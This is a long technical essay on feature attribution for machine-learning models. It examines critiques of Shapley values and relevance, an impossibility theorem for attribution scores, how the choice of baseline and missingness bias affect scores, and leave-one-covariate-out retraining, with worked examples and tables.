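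Huang and Marques-Silva use sets of features to define what matters to one prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

For the refused employee, the only minimal sufficient set is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so the tax return is irrelevant. Being an employee with bad payslips guarantees a refusal, and neither fact is enough alone.

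We can also ask which sets of features could flip the output if we changed only those features. The minimal ones here are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. Again $x_3$ is in neither, because a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), concludes that irrelevant features are never necessary, either to keep the prediction or to change it.

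This definition closely resembles the NESS test, a test for whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suppose a set is sufficient with feature $i$ but not without it. The set must contain a minimal sufficient set, which must include $i$ because the original set would otherwise be sufficient without it. So a feature is relevant exactly when it passes the NESS test, provided "sufficient" means sufficient whatever the other features are.

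Relevance is a weaker requirement than the but-for test. The lender approves a loan for an employee with good payslips and a good tax return, whose input is $(1, 1, 1)$. Changing $x_1$ alone would not affect the approval, but $x_1$ is relevant because being an employee with good payslips is a minimal guarantee of approval. Yet its Shapley value is zero. Fixing $x_1$ raises the average by 1/4 if we know that the payslips are good and lowers it by 1/4 if we know only that the tax return is good, and these changes cancel. At another input, the same classifier gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score.

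### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four binary features at all 16 inputs. For 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value at some input. For 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at some input, and for 11.90%, a relevant feature scored zero at some input. The first figure is less alarming than it looks because each function has 64 feature-input pairs where a mismatch could occur, and few of these functions resemble anything a developer would train.

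Their decision trees trained on six public datasets are better evidence. In 24% to 51% of all feature-input pairs, depending on the dataset, the feature was irrelevant but had a non-zero Shapley value. For 3% to 59% of inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in these trees. The trees had at most ten features, all binary, so the percentages may not carry over to large networks.

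These figures are for exact Shapley values. The SHAP software estimates those values, which adds further error. When Huang and Marques-Silva ran it on the same trees, it ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows how to build such cases with any number of features from three upwards. The method combines a strict rule and a lenient rule, where any input that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the lenient one, and adds a feature that decides which rule applies. Suppose a lender requires a job and savings from new customers but only a job from existing ones. An existing customer with no job and no savings fails under both rules, so being an existing customer is irrelevant to the refusal. But existing customers are approved more often overall, and the Shapley value of being one is +0.083.

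The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of functions that have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score. This bound is only about the square root of the number of all Boolean functions, or roughly 250 out of 65,536 for four features. It proves that such functions exist at every size, but not that they are common in large models.

Critics could object that Boolean classifiers are artificial and that treating classes as numbers makes little sense. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extended the examples to features with more than two values and to classifiers with several classes. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, then turned to models that predict a number. One of their examples has two binary features and an adjustable constant $\alpha$:

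| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 - 6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1 + 2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $(1, 1)$, the fact that $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Their Shapley values are 0 and $\alpha$, respectively. If $\alpha$ is 100, the irrelevant feature gets a score of 100 for an output of 1. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and with models that are as smooth as one likes, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output. However, they designed all of these models to produce misleading scores, so the examples do not show how often this happens with ordinary trained models.

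### What the Shapley value measures

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it measures something different. Someone who knows the lender's rule but nothing about the applicant would expect approval with probability 1/2. Learning that the tax return was good would raise this to 3/4, because the applicant might be self-employed. The score of +1/8 averages this change with the changes for people who already know one or both of the other features. So $x_3$ does affect what we should expect when some features are unknown, and its positive score correctly indicates that a good tax return favours approval.

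The score can even be useful to the refused applicant. If she became self-employed (changing $x_1$), the lender would approve the loan, but only because her tax return is good. The definition of relevance does not capture this, because it covers only features that guarantee the actual output or would have to change to flip it.

This defence is sound, but anyone who uses it gives up the claim that the feature mattered to this prediction. The network had all the features when it computed its output, and once $x_1$ is known to be 1, the value of $x_3$ makes no difference. Only the last row of the first table describes that situation. The Shapley value gives that row a weight of 1/3 and gives the remaining weight to hypothetical situations in which information is missing.

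Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguous phrase. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which says that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. They take this to cover irrelevant features. The example does not violate the dummy axiom, since $x_3$ changes $v$ in two of the four rows, but it refutes the stronger claim that irrelevant features always score zero, which is probably what many users have in mind.

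Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a more practical defence of SHAP. Some researchers who use it concede that it has limitations but point to its effectiveness, its part in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity does not establish rigour, and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their answer about citations is fair, but a discovery that SHAP suggested and a later experiment confirmed doesn't depend on the score having been right.

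### Scores that track relevance

The critics' own solution keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the average output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both take this approach. The version in Létoffé and colleagues is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the refused employee, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the approved one. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so there are no negative changes to cancel positive ones, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. These scores resemble measures of voting power, in which a voter matters by turning losing coalitions into winning ones. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) draws on the research into those measures, and *Rigorous Feature Importance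 Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) extends the idea to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output.

The corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that the tax return counted in the applicant's favour. For a model that predicts a number, the user has to decide how large a change in the output must be to count.

They are also hard to compute, because proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. For complex models, the tool nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. This can reintroduce the error of conditional Shapley values. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the sample, both features get a score of 1/2 even if the model uses only $x_1$.

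Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of irises, 0.37 for incomes and 0.0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the irises but fits the digits. The choice of definition therefore matters in practice, but the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful, because its only standard of correctness is the one built into nuSHAP.

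### An impossibility theorem

Relevance depends on every value a feature could have. Users often have a narrower question, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

They treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. The user asks how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value, and has two candidate answers, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises. The user must choose between them knowing only the model's attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the answer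 assumed to be true.

The theorem has three kinds of assumption:

- **The method** is complete and linear. The scores add up to the output minus its average over the baselines, and if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values qualify.
- **The feature** can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baselines sometimes give it a value outside the range the user is asking about.
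- **The possible models** include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, however the user interprets the scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

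The proof obtains the desired score by changing the model away from the input. Consider three networks with one feature, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. All three output −4 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Between 1.5 and 2.5, the first is flat, the second rises with a slope of 1 and the third falls with a slope of −1. Between 0 and 1.5, each network follows a straight line from −4 to its value at 1.5. By completeness, the score is $1 - (-4) = 5$ for all three, so we cannot tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

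We can produce any other score in the same way. If the networks output 1 at the baseline instead, all three scores are zero. With many baselines, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slope of a line outside the range until the average output has the required value. With many features, they use sums of one-feature functions, and linearity lets them treat each feature separately.

For a single baseline, then, the theorem follows from the fact that the difference between a function's values at two points does not determine its slope at either. The score of 5 still correctly measures how much the output would fall if the 2 were replaced with a 0. But a score based on one alternative value gives little information about the effects of others. Occlusion is not a complete method in general, but it also gives 5 for all three networks, so it is no better at this task.

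The theorem is also consistent with the proof that a non-zero score implies functional dependence. The network that is flat between 1.5 and 2.5 has a score of 5, and it depends on its feature because its output rises between 0 and 1.5. Bilodeau and colleagues write that users may do no better than guessing at "identifying whether the model depends on the feature". This is true of dependence near the input, but a non-zero score does show that the model depends on the feature somewhere.

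They illustrate the practical risk with a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a rule is either in force or not. But the worry is justified, because positive and negative effects can also cancel for binary features, as they did for the approved employee.

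### Does it happen on average?

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of one-feature models, $f(x) = a x^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the score with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$. They find that the signs disagree for at least a quarter of the models if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1.

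Their proof also requires the baselines to average zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition. For $n = 2$, the signs disagree 31% of the time when the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, but only about 2% of the time when 0.8 is the only baseline. The sign can therefore often mislead even in very simple models, but how often depends heavily on the baseline.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, and calculated scores for 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

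The experiments tested the scores on two tasks. In the first, called recourse, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the second, the user wants to know whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the network should ignore. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

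Part of the failure at recourse probably comes from the experiment's assumption that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative interventional Shapley value whenever it is below its average, although raising it would still raise the output. A user could get the direction right by dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

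Integrated Gradients had the same problem when its baseline was the average of the data, but not when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value lies below that. This may explain why the minimum worked better in the experiments. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores.

Switching to another method that satisfies the usual axioms may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that such methods tend to produce similar attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. This limit arises because several equally good models can rely on different features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues show that the scores for one fixed model do not determine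 its behaviour.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know about the model, then running the model to find out. To learn whether a slightly higher income would change the decision, we can enter slightly higher incomes and look at the outputs. This amounts to occlusion with many replacement values instead of one, chosen to suit the question.

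They also calculate how many runs are enough. Suppose the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$, and cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. It must then differ from its original value over a stretch at least $\varepsilon / L$ wide. If we try $n$ random values from the range, the probability that all of them miss this stretch is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L \delta}\right)^n$$

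Bilodeau and colleagues state the result with $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which is correct if the change peaks far enough inside the range to extend on both sides of the peak. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, eleven runs are enough to detect the change with a probability above 90%. If the output never changes, no run can show a change, so there are no false alarms.

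The number of runs required rises steeply when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same values of $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and for a large network that limit may be unknown or too high to be useful.

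None of this is a problem for the lender's rule. Rerunning it once with the tax return changed from good to bad shows that the tax return made no difference to the refusal. Running all eight possible inputs reveals every minimal sufficient set. Computing the Shapley values also requires all eight outputs, but it averages them into three numbers, and the user can't tell from those numbers that the tax return was irrelevant.

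## What can stand in for an absent feature in a trained network?

A trained network usually has no input value that means "missing". To compare the network's output with and without a feature, an attribution method has to replace the feature's value with another, and the choice of replacement can change the size or sign of a score, or make the score zero. The argument from blame depends on the assumption that the replacement produces the output the network would have given without the feature. That assumption can't be checked for most networks, because no such output exists.

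### Why a network cannot skip an input

The first layer of a typical network computes weighted sums such as

$$z = w_1 x_1 + \ldots + w_n x_n + b$$

Leaving the term for $x_i$ out of a weighted sum gives the same result as setting $x_i$ to 0, so omitting a feature still gives it a value. The meaning of 0 depends on the data's encoding. In many image files, it means black. In a patient's record, it could mean a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

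Ancona and colleagues trained their digit networks on images with a background value of −1 and a stroke value of 1, so their baseline of 0 was a grey halfway between the two. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the handwritten zero. Those pixels would have scored exactly 0 if the baseline had been the background colour.

One argument for using zero is that an all-zero input gives an output of zero for every class if the network has no bias terms (the $b$ in the sum above) and its activation functions pass through the origin. Ancona and colleagues found that the output is often near zero even with biases, and call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". But this argument applies to an input that is zero everywhere, whereas occlusion sets one feature to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model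 Debugging* that black is much harder to justify for a partly masked image.

Even a completely masked image may not be neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images that contained only the replacement. For most of the replacements they tried, the networks still confidently predicted particular classes.

### The usual substitutes

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, what they measure (such as the model's prediction or its error) and how they turn the measurements into a score. The paper traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

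Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write three common kinds of removal as one formula. The model's output when only the features in $S$ are present is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[F(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution from which the replacement values come. A single baseline is a distribution with all its weight on one value. The interventional and conditional Shapley values differ only in their choice of $q$.

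Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk as $(b - 5)^2$, where $b$ is the blood sugar level, and the data contain three patients with levels of 3, 5 and 7. For the patient with a level of 5, the risk is 0. Occlusion gives three different scores depending on the replacement:

| Replacement | Output after replacement | Score of blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | −25 |
| The mean, 5 | 0 | 0 |
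| A random patient's level | 8/3 on average | −8/3 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The patient's risk is the same as it would be at the average blood sugar level, and much lower than it would be at a level of zero. A doctor who saw only the score of zero might conclude that the model ignores blood sugar.

For images, the simplest substitute is a constant colour such as black or average grey. Using one assumes that the colour is neutral, but patches of it add edges that were not in the picture. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) count these edges as new information in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) add in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the shape of the masked area can influence the prediction. For example, blacking out a bird along its outline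 leaves a silhouette of the bird.

Blurring avoids hard edges by mixing each pixel with its neighbours. It removes fine detail but keeps large areas of colour, so a blurred blue sky is still blue. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a blurred baseline may therefore give less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise removes those areas of colour too, but its neighbouring pixels are independent of each other, unlike those in photographs.

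Another option is to draw replacements from the data, such as the blood sugar of another patient or the pixels of another photograph. Each value is then realistic on its own, though the combination may be impossible. Conditional removal prevents this by drawing only values that fit the remaining features, but it can give non-zero scores to features the model ignores.

An image generator can fill the gap left by a removed feature with something plausible, but what is plausible depends on the rest of the picture. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies a husky by the snow behind it. If we remove the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes and the snow wrongly appears not to matter. If we remove the dog, the generator fills that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

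### When the baseline decides whether a score is zero

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, as with the blackbird's black pixels. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance between the feature and its baseline, $x_i - x'_i$, and the slopes accumulated along the path. If the distance is zero, so is the score, however steep the slopes are.

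Sturmfels and colleagues consider replacing each pixel with the value furthest from it, turning dark pixels white and light ones black, so that no pixel automatically scores zero. But the resulting baseline looks rather like a photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the picture.

A more popular remedy is to average the scores over many baselines. One such method, expected gradients, applies Integrated Gradients with baselines drawn from the training data. A pixel may equal its baseline in some draws but seldom in all of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods of this kind as ways to depend less on any one baseline. The user still has to choose a distribution to draw from, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this just postpones the problem. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want researchers to report the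 baseline along with the heat map.

The baseline can also decide whether a Shapley value is zero, even if the feature is not at its baseline. Ren and colleagues use a function like

$$F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$$

at the input $(3, 4)$, where the output is 1. With a baseline of $(2, 3)$, both features get a Shapley value of 1/2. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Switching $x_2$ on first lowers the output from 2 to −1, and switching it on after $x_1$ raises it from −2 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

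Ren and colleagues regard $(2, 3)$ as the correct baseline because it gives the simplest explanation. They split the output into effects of single features and of groups of features acting together. The effect of a group $S$ is

$$U_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|} \, v(S')$$

With the baseline $(2, 3)$, the only effect is 1, for the two features together. With $(1, 1)$, there are four effects: 2 for the empty set, −4 for $x_1$, −3 for $x_2$ and 6 for the pair. These also add up to 1, because the positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

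Ren and colleagues then measured how much of the original effects remained after masking and how much the masking added. Lower ratios are better:

| Replacement | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was the worst replacement for the digits, and the mean was the worst for the photographs. The learned baseline came first on both, as expected, because Ren and colleagues had designed it to remove existing effects without adding new ones. Their standard also assumes that the simplest explanation is right. The function itself does not define $x_1 = 2$ as the absence of $x_1$.

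### Can experiments find the best baseline?

Baselines are commonly compared with a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the output falls. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images that a network had classified correctly. Baselines of random noise and of training images did best in most cases, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. The test has to replace the pixels with something, so it can favour baselines that resemble that replacement.

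Picard and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. The ranking depended heavily on which replacement the deletion test used. A linear model shows why. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, while adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value. Tests that set features to zero therefore favour methods such as gradient times input, and tests that add noise favour methods that use the gradient alone.

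They also measured how much information each replacement removed and how unusual it made the image, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Picard and colleagues got a better trade-off by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer close to zero. The resulting image looks very different across networks, which suggests that no single image is "empty" for all of them.

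Newer experiments confirm that Integrated Gradients can be sensitive to its baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 on the DiffID benchmark with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean and 0.304 with a blurred image, where higher is better. The score of the paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline to the input, varied by only 0.03.

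The choice of baseline may matter less for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to explain a model that measures psychological traits of a text, such as how much agency it expresses. All the baselines it tested performed about equally well. The baseline may still matter for other kinds of text model, but researchers can test whether it does in a given case.

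### A score that comes entirely from impossible inputs

Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, and a network combines their readings as

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

On all real data the second term is zero, so the output is $x_1$. When both thermometers read 1, the output is 1. If we occlude $x_2$ with a baseline of 0, the output rises to 6, so $x_2$ gets a score of −5. This score comes entirely from the network's behaviour at $(1, 0)$, an input that never occurs.

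Other methods handle the same case very differently:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline 0 | −4 | −5 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion with a value that fits the other reading | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value also uses impossible inputs, but here their effects cancel. Integrated Gradients avoids impossible inputs because the two readings are equal everywhere on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The function has a kink along this line, where software sets the slope of the second term to zero. In the last row, the replacement for a missing reading is always 1 because the other thermometer reads 1. Neither replacement changes the output, so both features score zero.

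A simpler network, $G(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, gives the same output as $F$ on all real data, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Yet occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1 and 0 for $G$, and −4 and −5 for $F$.

Conditional removal gives $F$ and $G$ equal scores, as it does any two models that agree on real data. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, with conditional removal, two models' outputs for partial inputs can differ by no more than the models differ on real data. With a baseline or independent random draws, the limit is the largest difference over all inputs, including impossible ones. Lin and colleagues also cite work showing that developers can exploit this to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, by building a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the artificial inputs these methods create.

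Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee when the input changes, however. Suppose a model's output can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and we move the input by a distance $r$. With a baseline or independent draws, the list of occlusion scores or Shapley values for $n$ features moves by at most

$$2\sqrt{n}\,L\,r$$

With conditional removal, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size the output can have and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change. No finite $M$ exists for two thermometers that always agree and can show any temperature, because the slightest change in one reading rules out the old value of the other. These are upper limits, so the actual scores may be much more stable.

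### Missingness bias in real networks

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that comes from imitating missing features. They compared two image networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, whose sliding filters need a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a list of patches, so a researcher can delete a patch instead of painting over it.

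In one experiment, researchers removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting them for ViT-S. Once a quarter of a photograph was black, ResNet-50's predictions had largely lost their connection to it. With half blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of important evidence can't be the main reason they changed. ViT-S often kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, the new one was usually related to the old.

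A photograph covered with black squares looks somewhat like a crossword puzzle. If blacking out a patch lowers the score for "flatworm", the patch may have contained part of the flatworm, or the black square may have made the picture look more like a crossword. Occlusion measures only the change in score, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of replacement colour has a large effect on attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. The explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did. In a deletion test, removing the regions LIME had picked changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing random regions. For ViT-S with deleted patches, LIME's explanation clearly did better than a random one. Those explanations also don't depend on a replacement colour,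 because deleting patches doesn't require one.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan in black changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An attribution method that relied on this comparison would credit the irrelevant parts with the tumour diagnosis.

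To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of predictions for class $c$ on the original inputs and $p'_c$ the share on the masked ones, the bias is

$$\sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if the share of predictions in each class stays the same. On one of the three medical image datasets, it was 0.17 with black patches and 0.097 with the average colour. For a network with two classes, 0.17 would correspond to a shift from an even split to about 78% and 22%. The measure tracks only the overall shares, so it would miss errors that cancel out.

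To reduce the bias, they leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that the output for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the original. This reduced the bias on that dataset to 0.009. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial effect that doesn't require resource-intensive changes to the network.

The correction also means that the scores explain the corrected model rather than the original network. If a single correction applies to all inputs, a feature that the network does not use still has no effect on the corrected output. But Sridhar and colleagues recommend several corrections, each for a different share of masked features. Masking one more feature can then change which correction applies, and so change the output, even if the network does not use that feature. A non-zero score would no longer prove that the network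 depends on the feature.

Text has similar problems. A researcher can delete a word from a sentence, but many methods replace it with a special mask token or with zeros. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with the mask token to explain a prediction produces the same input whatever the word was. The training data for this task never contained that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on its earlier training and random starting weights.

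Suppose two copies of this model both score the word "good" at 0.9, but the first scores the mask token at 0.2 and the second scores it at 0.9. The attribution of "good" is then 0.7 in the first copy and zero in the second, though both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. They propose training the model on masked inputs too.

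### Should attribution methods avoid unusual inputs?

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, arguing that it is the only kind consistent with the standard rules of probability. If we don't know a patient's blood sugar, we can still infer which levels are likely from the rest of the record, and a prediction without that entry should average over those levels. These distributions are hard to estimate, though, and a poor estimate can still produce impossible combinations of values.

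Occlusion with realistic replacements gives both thermometer readings a score of zero, even though the output always equals the temperature they report. When features duplicate one another, removing the information in one of them may not change the output, even if the network depends heavily on that feature. A method that uses only realistic inputs can therefore miss a dependence that an unrealistic input would reveal.

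Deleting a patch or a word avoids the need for a replacement, and the network can then produce an output without the feature. But a network trained only on complete pictures may behave oddly when parts are missing. Models designed for missing values can also have problems. When Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees and accepts blank entries, using the blanks appeared to increase the bias on two medical datasets.

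Others could reply that unusual inputs are not a problem, because the network's response to them is part of its behaviour. Hase and colleagues concede much of this. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about what caused the change in output, which was the replacement of the features. A network trained on masked inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different network.

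This reply is right about functional dependence, and the second thermometer's score of −5 could also be useful to an engineer. If that thermometer broke and showed 0, the output would rise from 1 to 6, which matches the score. For a pixel in a photograph, the corresponding fault would be a dead spot on the camera's sensor.

But the reply doesn't justify the comparison with blame. The score shows what the output would have been if the second thermometer had read 0 instead of 1, not what it would have been without that thermometer. $F$ has no output for a single reading, and getting one would require building or training another network.

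## Does retraining without the feature settle the matter?

Retraining without a feature shows whether a task requires the feature, but not whether the original network used it. The new network never had the feature as an input, so nobody has to choose a replacement value for it. But this compares two different networks, and the new one may have learned to get the same information from the remaining features.

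### Leave-one-covariate-out

Statisticians call a feature a covariate. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed measuring a feature's importance by leaving it out and fitting the model again. They fit a model $\hat\mu$ to part of the data, delete feature $j$ from that data and fit a second model $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$ in the same way. For a new case with features $X$ and outcome $Y$, they then compare the two errors:

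$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

This number is positive if the model without the feature makes the larger error. Its mean or median over many new cases measures the feature's importance for the task as a whole. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives a version of the average for any measure of error, such as squared error.

In one example, Lei and colleagues generated 200 cases with 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. They fitted a lasso to half of the cases, and it kept those five features and 12 irrelevant ones. They left out each of the 17 in turn, refitted the lasso and compared the errors on the other half of the cases. The error clearly rose when they left out one of the five relevant features, but hardly changed when they left out one of the other 12.

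The original lasso had non-zero coefficients for those 12 features, so its output depended on them. Non-zero attribution scores for these features would therefore describe the model correctly, even though leave-one-covariate-out correctly showed that the task did not require them.

### Two networks that retraining cannot tell apart

Redundant features cause a more serious mismatch. Return to the two thermometers whose readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal, and suppose that the target is the temperature they show. Raskutti and colleagues use features like these to compare two functions that predict the target perfectly:

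$$f_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_2, \qquad f_{\text{single}} = x_2$$

When both thermometers read 2 and the baseline is 0, the slopes are constant, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by 2.

| | $f_{\text{average}}$ | $f_{\text{single}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients score of $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients score of $x_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Rise in error after retraining without $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
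| Rise in error after retraining without $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |

A model retrained without $x_1$ can copy $x_2$, and vice versa. Leave-one-covariate-out therefore assigns no importance to either thermometer, although $f_{\text{single}}$ computes its whole output from $x_2$. If that thermometer broke, $f_{\text{single}}$ would give wrong temperatures, even though another model could predict the temperature without it.

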